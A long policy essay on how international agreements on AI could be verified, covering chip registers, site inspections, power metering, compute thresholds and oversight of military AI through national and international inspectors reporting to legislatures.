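For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the technical literature and interviewed 18 experts. They divided the monitor's job into four questions. Did the chips do the work that their owner declared? Did that work comply with the rules? Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs? Does anyone have an undeclared large data centre? A cheat will look for the weakest point, so the whole system is only about as reliable as its least reliable answer. The study covers the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months and excludes smaller activities.

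**Chip registers** would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from manufacture to disposal. Belfield thinks a basic version would need reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. With occasional physical checks, a register can show that chips are where they should be, but not what they are computing. It also reveals how much computing power each owner has, and a list of military data centres could help an enemy choose targets for air strikes. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register needs hardly any new technology, although tracing chips sold before it began would be tedious.

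**Site inspections** let people count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and look for tampering. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, then negotiate access for independent evaluators. An inspection shows what hardware is in a building on a particular day, but almost nothing about the models running on it. It may also reveal how a company connects and cools its machines, so Belfield would limit inspectors to chips or racks chosen at random. The procedures could draw on decades of nuclear and chemical inspections.

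**Power use** indicates how hard the chips are working. Meters inside a data centre are more informative than satellite images of its cooling equipment, but neither can show which job is running. They are mainly useful for limiting how much work an owner could have hidden. Baker and colleagues would combine these measurements with separate, secure computers that would repeat samples of the declared work and check whether the total added up. The readings would reveal when a company is busy, and repeating the work would require the company to put its model and data into the secure computers. Ordinary power meters are old technology, but tamper-proof sensors and methods for interpreting the readings still need development.

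**Workload records** list the jobs the chips ran and the code, data and model each job used. Developers save copies of the unfinished model at intervals during training. A verifier could start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matched the following copy. This would help to prove that a declared training run was genuine, but it would not reveal a run the developer had not declared. Companies already keep many of these records, but nobody has a fully reliable way to detect sophisticated forgeries.

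Workload records also contain the industry's most valuable secrets. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the missing evidence in general terms. A company that is this cautious with American evaluators it has invited in will be more cautious with inspectors from rival states. Some figures are less sensitive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes how the company allocates its compute, and a monitor could compare such a breakdown with measurements of the total.

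**Tamper-resistant chip features** could eventually let a verifier confirm more than other methods would, while revealing less. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which can keep a signed record of the chip's activity. Confidential Computing lets the owner and the verifier agree on a test, run it on encrypted data and see only the result, such as a pass or a fail. A chip could also reply to a timed signal, and the delay would show the maximum distance it could be from the sender. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current protections. The verifier also has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Some versions could shut down chips remotely, so the study recommends requiring several parties to approve any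 shutdown.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats domestic regulation and treaty verification as problems with different requirements. A national regulator that finds an anomalous record can order the company to explain it, but an international monitor has to consider that the government may have helped forge it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have the operators of large computing facilities report to both their national agency and an international one. A ministry could not then secretly alter the figures before they reached the international agency, although it could still pressure the operator.

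Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary spying could start sooner than most of the technical methods. They work best when a violation requires many people, since any of them might reveal it.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

A worked example shows why monitors are interested in chips. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. Each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, after allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so:

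chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

The developer could use half as many chips for 200 days, but either way it would need a large building and a lot of electricity. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run would draw about 40 megawatts. A register would show a chip purchase of that size, inspectors could count the machines, and the power company would notice the demand.

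Hiding the run inside a larger business would be easier. Belfield mentions a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus, where this run would use about 4 per cent of the power. A monitor would then have to account for everything else the campus did.

Suppose a company declares 100,000 of the same chips and says they are all serving customers. Over 100 days they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the monitor's estimate of their work could be wrong by 5 per cent, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations might be unexplained. That is well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold but above the one the EU uses for systemic risk. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plants, where a small percentage error in measuring plutonium can amount to more than a bomb's worth.

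An unexplained gap would not prove that the company had cheated. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitor first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a temporary pause or partial penalties. The monitor would still rely on governments to impose sanctions.

### The shrinking training run

In early December Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many had used considerably fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A monitor that looked only for runs above 10²⁶ would have missed most of the year's new models from a leading developer.

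The obvious response is to lower the threshold. At 10²⁵ operations, the same calculation gives about 2,900 chips for 100 days, which is within the range that Baker and colleagues think a monitor could cover. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴, which needs only about 290 chips. They also suggested licensing data centres with more than 1,000 chips, so at today's chip speeds a developer could train a model that needed a licence in a data centre too small to need one.

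Better software is also reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability, according to Epoch AI, a research group. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 4,800 in a year and 800 the year after.

Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives a larger figure, estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. That is the cost of getting answers from a model, which also depends on hardware and prices, so the estimate does not translate directly into training compute. If training requirements did fall that fast, the 29,000 chips would become about 2,200 after a year and 170 after two.

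McCandlish's disclosure immediately started an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it bad news for most international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored groups of chips might already be dangerous or soon become so. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and new methods made training three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

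Nesov is right that large runs have not disappeared, but his example also shows how a fixed threshold fails, since another threefold improvement would take the rival well below it. Supporters of both plans anticipated this problem. Belfield wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on compute can keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the newest systems while governments prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread. This aim is worthwhile but much more modest than a permanent ban.

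Keeping the threshold up to date is also difficult, because a monitor has to know how efficient the best methods are, and companies want to hide their efficient methods most of all. As a partial solution, Trager and colleagues suggest comparing the compute that models used with their scores on standard tests. That would let a regulator estimate efficiency without learning the methods.

A limit could instead apply to a measurement of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for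 pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. An outside monitor would also have to run the model to measure its loss, which requires access that counting chips does not.

### Why military use is harder to see

A frontier model needs an industrial site for training but can run on a single server. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-word report of 1,300 tokens, which is fewer than the chip in the earlier example does in a second.

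Suppose an army wanted 10,000 such reports a day, each assessing a possible target. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text, so assume that they run at a tenth of the earlier speed. A server with eight chips would still finish the day's reports in under two and a half hours. Its electricity use would be too small to detect by satellite, and eight chips would be far below any sensible threshold for a register or an inspection. The army would not need to train the model itself, because it could buy one or download one whose weights are public.

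Small specialised models are even harder to find. A drone may run its image-recognition software on a chip very different from those in a data centre. Baker and colleagues list limits on specialised military models among the rules a state might want to verify, but warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. They think secure chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between chips, might be able to track even small-scale use of a frontier model. The other methods would probably fail, because small jobs would fall within the sensors' margin of error and only a few people would need to know about them.

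Even if a monitor found every server, it could not easily tell what the models running on them were for. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI as unusually small. Their survey of military systems includes software that combines command, targeting and report writing. The chips, weights and power use could be identical for summarizing fuel deliveries and listing buildings to bomb, and the only differences would be in the requests, the answers and what officers did with them.

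A secure chip might one day run an agreed test on those requests without showing them to the inspector. But the test would have to recognise targeting in every form, including in requests that never used the word. A request to find trucks near a bridge could come from an engineer planning repairs or an officer planning a strike. To tell them apart, the monitor would need information that no chip contains, namely which unit made the request and what happened next.

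Simmons-Edler and colleagues would judge military AI by its behaviour, with stricter oversight wherever machine learning is necessary to a system and helps to select targets or advise on lethal force, even if a person approves the strike. This rule is better than one based on compute because it covers the software on that single server. But it is much harder to check from outside, since an inspector would have to know how officers used the advice.

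### Measurements and records

A monitor's chances of success therefore depend heavily on what a state has promised. Some of the measurements in the table below need chips and sensors that are not yet reliable.

| Claim about military AI | What measurement could establish | What would need records or interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre holds a certain number of chips | The number and identity of the chips on the day of a visit | Past purchases and transfers |
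| The army has no large undeclared data centre | Strong clues from chip sales, electricity and satellite images, but no certainty | Leads from staff and suppliers |
| The army has not trained a model above a set amount of compute | Whether known chips could have done so, within a margin of error | What the chips did instead |
| A particular server runs the declared model | Whether the model matches, while the inspector or a secure chip is checking | Earlier versions, and copies elsewhere |
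| A weapon stops when its operator orders it to | Whether the tested weapon obeys under test conditions | Later software changes and failures in the field |
| The army uses a model for logistics but not targeting | Almost nothing | Requests, answers and the orders that followed |
| A person properly reviewed every strike that AI proposed | Almost nothing | Targeting logs with times, and interviews with officers |
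| AI has no part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | System designs, procedures and exercise reports |

Measurement is most useful for checking promises about quantities of hardware and large training runs, and least useful for those about human control, which dominate diplomatic talks on military AI. A treaty that limited only compute would be easier to verify, but an army could obey it completely while letting software choose its targets.

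Measurement could still help test the records. A secure counter on a declared server might show that the model had produced ten million tokens in a month. If the army handed over logs containing only six million, inspectors would know that some were missing without reading any of them. They would not know whether the missing logs concerned air strikes or fuel deliveries, and even a complete set could contain false entries about what an officer had checked. Someone authorized to read the secret logs would have to compare them with the orders and question the people who gave those orders.

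## How a monitor and a national overseer could fit together

The person who compares targeting logs with orders could work for an international monitor, a national overseer, or a joint team. The choice affects whether legislators hear about a breach. The nine cases offer some guidance on which to choose, although none has an international inspector who reports to a legislature.

### The cases side by side

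| Case | Who grants access | Who sees raw information | Who receives findings | What follows a refusal | What the legislature does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI regulator (FRONTIER Act, July text) | The developer, because the law requires it | A licensed verifier | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order | Receives a copy of every emergency order |
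| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | The Atomic Energy Commission, under a statute | 18 legislators and their staff | Both chambers, usually with a finished bill | The commission risked its programmes, money and reappointments | Questioned officials and helped make decisions |
| Citizens' assembly (France) | The government | Members, who saw expert evidence but no secrets | The president and the public | Criticism | Voted on the bill the government wrote |
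| American military AI (June Senate text) | The Pentagon | Operators, testers and investigators in the Pentagon | Pentagon officials, with reports to Congress | Congress can withhold money or block nominees | Reads reports and sets the budget |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody | Each state alone | Other states, if a government tells them | Nothing | Can question ministers about their promises |
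| Nuclear safeguards | The state, under its agreement | Agency inspectors | The state and the agency's Board | The Board can go to the Security Council | Has no set role, but can question ministers |
| Chemical weapons inspections | The state, sometimes after a judge issues a warrant | Inspectors, within managed access | All member states, after a challenge inspection | Members can suspend voting rights | Passes the national law and, in the United States, gets a yearly report |
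| Torture prevention | The state, to both bodies | National and international inspectors | The government and the national body | A UN committee can publish the report | Can read the national body's annual report |
| Proposed AI inspectorate | National regulators or companies | National inspectors or the agency's own | The agency and its members | Loss of chip supplies or trade | Passes the licensing law |

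The treaties with the strongest inspections give legislators very little information. The IAEA's model nuclear agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), requires the agency to give its results to "the State", which in practice means a ministry or a nuclear regulator. After a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, a foreign ministry could read the report before the host country's legislators did. Of the three inspection treaties, only the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) gives an independent national inspectorate the right to contact the international inspectors.

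National law can fill some of this gap. The American act that implements the chemical weapons treaty lets the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee demand in writing the confidential business information the government acquired under the treaty. Anyone in government who wrongly discloses that information faces up to five years in prison. A law on military AI could copy both provisions, and the minority member's right to demand information would be especially useful when the president's party controls the committee.

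### Four ways to weaken domestic accountability

A government may cite its promises to foreign partners as a reason to withhold information from legislators. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched data from an internet hub for terms, called selectors, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied. In 2013 the press reported that the two agencies' surveillance had affected Germans and EU offices. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, opened an inquiry and asked for the lists of selectors. The government refused because the United States had not agreed, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016).

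The judges held that a promise under international law cannot by itself limit parliament's right to evidence, because such a promise does not have constitutional rank. But they accepted the government's view that handing over the lists would damage intelligence cooperation and therefore Germany's security. The government's case was stronger because it had told the inquiry what the cooperation was about and how many selectors the BND had rejected. A dispute over an AI treaty could easily end the same way. The minister would only need to argue that breaking the treaty's secrecy clause would do serious harm, not that the treaty overrode the constitution.

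Four years later the court suggested a solution in a case that Reporters Without Borders brought against BND surveillance. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* requires independent oversight bodies with their own budgets, staff and procedures, which carry out random checks on their own initiative. It also requires that the "third party rule" not obstruct them. Under that rule, an intelligence service passes on foreign intelligence only with the supplier's consent. The judges wanted future agreements written so that overseers no longer count as third parties. Some EU countries already give their overseers full access on this basis, according to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, part of a 2017 report by the EU's fundamental rights agency.

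An AI treaty should name both the national overseer and a legislative committee as authorised readers. The committee should be named separately because the German court wanted the overseers to stay outside parliament, so a government could obey the ruling and still tell legislators very little. Legislators don't reliably learn more after a scandal either. In Norway, the head of the security police resigned after the public learned that his service had been working with Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, but parliament's oversight committee still found out little about the relationship.

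An international inspection report that finds no violations can also do harm if a minister presents it as a substitute for judgement at home. Inspectors would check only whether the state had followed the rule in the treaty. They might confirm that a person had approved every strike without asking whether the strikes were wise, whether they were legal under national law or how many civilians died. Wills and Buckland (2012), who studied the overseers of intelligence services, warn that incomplete access can create a false sense of accountability.

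National overseers also cannot check everything. The Dutch intelligence overseer, quoted in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, the full EU report, said that it often cannot establish whether a foreign service collected data lawfully before sharing it. The same problem will arise when armies exchange targeting data, and a monitor with access to both countries could help solve it.

Voters can punish a minister who misuses AI, but they cannot dismiss an international official. An inspector who only reports facts needs less democratic control than one who can order an army to switch off a targeting system during a war. If such an order were mistaken and soldiers died, nobody would answer for it at an election. A monitor should therefore investigate and report, and leave the remedy to domestic bodies. The monitor would still need oversight itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that "there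 is no last checker, only the next one", and want the body that judges AI companies to publish its own funding, decisions and mistakes.

Fear of leaks can discourage officials from keeping records. An officer who expects foreigners to read the log may make decisions by telephone, and a ministry may stop writing down why it approved a system. The monitor, the overseer and the legislature would then all lose the record. *Surveillance by intelligence services* notes that Croatia, Estonia, Germany and Hungary require their intelligence services to record exchanges with foreign partners, although the third party rule can be an obstacle. For military AI, software should create the basic log automatically, and the law should treat a missing entry as a breach. The monitor should read records on site and take no copies. Some risk of leaks would remain, because inspectors would remember what they had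 read.

### Secret contents, visible records

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule that would help with several of these problems: the content of a record could be classified, but never its existence. Every defence programme that deploys frontier AI would have to keep a register of decisions, and anyone who withheld part of a record from the public summary would have to give a reason and a time limit. Legislatures could enforce this by attaching conditions to the programmes' funding.

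The rule would work best if the entries had consecutive numbers. A committee that had seen findings 1 to 6 and finding 8 would know to ask for finding 7. A minister who relied on treaty secrecy would have to defend withholding that particular document, and could not pretend there was nothing to discuss. A unit that stopped keeping records would leave an obvious gap.

German courts have treated numbers in a similar way. In 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had violated the rights of a member of the Bundestag by refusing to say how many staff the domestic intelligence agency had posted abroad between 2015 and 2019. Such a total is far less sensitive than the staff's names or tasks.

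But it goes too far as an absolute rule. Sometimes the existence of a programme is itself secret, for instance if an enemy does not know that software can recognise its submarines. In those cases, the public could see only the total number of records, while the committee and the national overseer could see the full register.

### Three designs

If several democracies agree that a person must review the evidence before every strike that AI proposes, someone has to check that they comply. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact mentions independent checks but leaves open who would do them.

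The monitor could inspect military sites directly and report to the government and the other members, much as chemical weapons inspectors do. Because it would not have to rely on anyone else's records, it would be well placed to expose a ministry that lies to its own overseer. But legislators would learn only what the government passed on. Unelected foreign officials would in effect decide what counted as a breach, and nobody at home would be equipped to contradict them. Officers would also have a strong reason to keep sensitive matters off the record. Governments may never accept this design. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects armies to audit their AI internally but thinks extensive outside evaluation is unlikely because armies classify so much.

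Alternatively, the monitor could check the national overseer's work. Nuclear safeguards started this way, with the IAEA checking each state's own accounts. For military AI, the overseer's security-cleared inspectors would read the logs at every site. The monitor would then pick some of their reports at random and repeat those inspections under managed access. It could begin with something less intrusive, like the peer reviews of national nuclear accounting that the IAEA (2021) has offered on request since 2004.

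Having the international monitor check the national overseer would expose fewer secrets to foreigners, so ministers would have less excuse to shut legislators out and officers would have less reason to stop writing things down. The overseer, which the legislature could question, would make the main judgement. The design fails if the overseer is timid or dishonest. If the ministry appoints its head and selects its files, the monitor may end up certifying oversight that is only for show, and the minister can then cite that certification in parliament. Unlike a nuclear accounting office, an AI overseer could not do its job without ever embarrassing a minister, so it would need the independence that the German court demanded.

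Under paired inspection, the monitor and the national overseer could visit any site, together or separately, and both would report to the legislature. The torture-prevention protocol comes closest to this. A minister could hardly substitute a monitor's report that found no problems for domestic judgement if the overseer's report arrived with it, and a committee that received both could ask why they differed. The monitor's officials would still be unelected, but their only power would be to inform elected representatives. The protocol also forbids punishing anyone for giving either body information, "whether true or false". An operator who wanted to report a commander would need that protection and an explicit exception to military secrecy law.

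The main weakness of paired inspection is the risk of leaks. Two teams and a committee would all hold sensitive material, and one newspaper story could persuade a ministry to keep less detailed records. Paired inspection would also cost more, and each body might assume that the other had inspected properly.

In a first agreement, armies would probably accept at most a monitor that checks the overseer. The treaty could let the monitor move to paired inspection wherever its results and the overseer's disagreed. In either case, the monitor should send its findings directly to the legislature.

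### Twenty sites and five visits

Suppose a democracy's forces use AI for targeting at 20 sites, two of which break the rule on human review, and the monitor visits five sites at random each year. Random selection has good precedents. The UN's torture inspectors had to draw their first programme of visits by lot, and nuclear inspectors can make some of their routine visits unannounced, using random sampling.

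One of the two offending sites escapes the draw with a probability of 15/20. If it does, the other escapes with a probability of 14/19, so:

chance of visiting at least one = 1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 45%

If the breaches continue and the monitor draws again from all the sites the following year, the chance over two years rises to 69 per cent. Excluding sites already visited would raise it to 76 per cent, but staff at those sites would then know that nobody was coming back until the cycle ended.

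Visiting a site doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice what is wrong. Suppose they recognise a breach only half the time. The chance that they visit exactly one offending site is 39.5 per cent, and the chance that they visit both, which gives them two opportunities, is 5.3 per cent:

chance of detection in a year = (0.395 × 0.5) + (0.053 × 0.75) ≈ 24%

The monitor would therefore report no breach in about three years out of four, even though a tenth of the sites were breaking the rule. A minister who offered that result as proof of compliance would be misleading parliament. Legislators should ask how many sites the inspectors saw and how often they would expect to miss a breach.

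A national overseer can improve these odds because it needs no interpreters or managed access and can afford to visit every site. If it visited all 20 sites each year and, like the monitor, recognised half the breaches, it would find at least one of the two 75 per cent of the time. Adding the monitor's five visits would raise that to 81 per cent if the two teams' mistakes were unrelated, but a well-forged log could fool both.

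The monitor adds only six percentage points to the chance of finding a breach, but it is most valuable when the overseer has found one and kept quiet about it. The chance that anyone honest will find the breach then falls to 24 per cent a year. That is low, but an official tempted to cover up a breach would face that risk every year.

### From a log entry to a remedy

Suppose the countries have chosen paired inspection, and one of the five visits reaches an offending site. A foreign inspector from the monitor and one from the national overseer pick 200 approved strikes at random from the numbered register. The log records when each target appeared on the screen, whether the officer opened the evidence and when they approved the strike. The foreign inspector sees only those entries, with names and coordinates covered, while the overseer's inspector can read everything. In 46 of the 200 cases,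 the officer never opened the evidence. The inspectors learn from interviews that the commander had told the unit to clear its queue before the end of each shift.

These records will exist only if the army asked for them when it bought the software. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe the contract as a critical opportunity because it determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. They also found it difficult to establish how governments apply their promises about responsible AI when they buy it. Argüello advises buyers to examine audit rights and remote updates too. Otherwise the supplier could change the approval screen between visits without the inspectors knowing.

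Each inspector writes up the finding within a week, after hearing the commander's side. The ministry may black out operational details but not the finding's number, its date or the rule concerned. Both reports go on the same day to the minister, the chair of the defence committee and the committee's senior opposition member. The public register records that the year's third finding concerns human review, that its contents will stay secret for five years to protect current operations, and that the ministry must answer within 30 days.

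The committee then asks the minister and the commander, in closed session, whether any of the 46 strikes killed the wrong people and whether other units have the same instruction about clearing the queue. The ministry has to accept the finding or reject it with written reasons. This is stricter than the torture protocol, which sets no deadline for a reply.

In this case the ministry accepts. It withdraws the instruction, starts disciplinary proceedings against the commander and orders an investigation of the 46 strikes. It also requires the supplier to keep the approval button locked until the officer has opened the evidence. Officers could still open the evidence without considering it, so both inspectors return three months later, outside the random draw, to check whether officers open the evidence and how long they spend on it.

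If the ministry had rejected the finding, the committee could have held back money for the software. The overseer could have taken the matter to court, where a security-cleared advocate would have argued the case. The monitor could only have told the other members that the breach was continuing.

### The objection from sovereignty

Many legislators would object that an elected government should answer only to its own voters. A foreign inspector may come from a rival country and has no responsibility for the host's defence. American law on chemical inspections already reflects this worry. Congress let the president reject individual inspectors for reasons such as a risk to national security or the economy, and no court can review the decision. But the president must tell Congress each year how many inspectors the United States has barred.

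Paired inspection can meet much of this objection. The government could turn down a particular inspector, and the monitor could not give the army orders. A country could withdraw, as it can from the torture protocol on a year's notice. The objection also assumes that voters now control how their army uses AI. If the government hides that use from its own legislature, keeping inspectors out protects ministers more than voters.

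Timing is a harder problem, because a visit during a war could put troops in danger. INFCIRC/153 has a sensible rule for this kind of situation. If a state concludes that unusual circumstances require it to limit access, the state and the agency must promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its job, and the agency's head reports each arrangement to the Board. An AI treaty could require the same report to go to the national legislature, so that members would notice if a temporary restriction was becoming permanent. The U.S. Congress included no such safeguard when it gave the president the power to refuse chemical inspections on national security grounds.

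### States without an independent overseer

An autocracy could create an inspectorate in name only, staff it with loyal officers and have its parliament approve the reports. Democracies would then open their armies to searching national and international inspections, while their rivals faced only the international one. Marijan points out that democracies already tend to disclose more about their forces than authoritarian governments do. They might reveal weaknesses and learn little in return.

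Nuclear inspectors have dealt for decades with national systems whose effectiveness, Chitumbo wrote, may differ widely in practice. INFCIRC/153 therefore makes the intensity of inspections depend partly on how good a state's system is, including whether the plants' operators are independent of it. An AI monitor could check whether each country's overseer has its own budget, can enter a site without the ministry's permission, and has ever published something the ministry disliked. A country that failed these tests would get more visits.

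A monitor would need many extra visits to make up for the lack of an honest overseer. In the 20-site example, making ten visits a year instead of five would raise the chance of detection from 24 to 44 per cent. The monitor would have to visit all 20 sites to reach the 75 per cent that a good overseer could achieve alone. An autocracy might also call the extra visits discrimination and refuse to join.

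Democracies could limit what they disclosed by sending the full reports only to their own committees. Other members would learn only whether the monitor had found a breach and whether the government had corrected it. A national overseer is worth having even if no rival copies it, because it can catch a faulty targeting system before the system kills the country's own soldiers or the wrong people abroad. But a democracy would still need satellites and spies to learn what a rival outside the treaty is doing.
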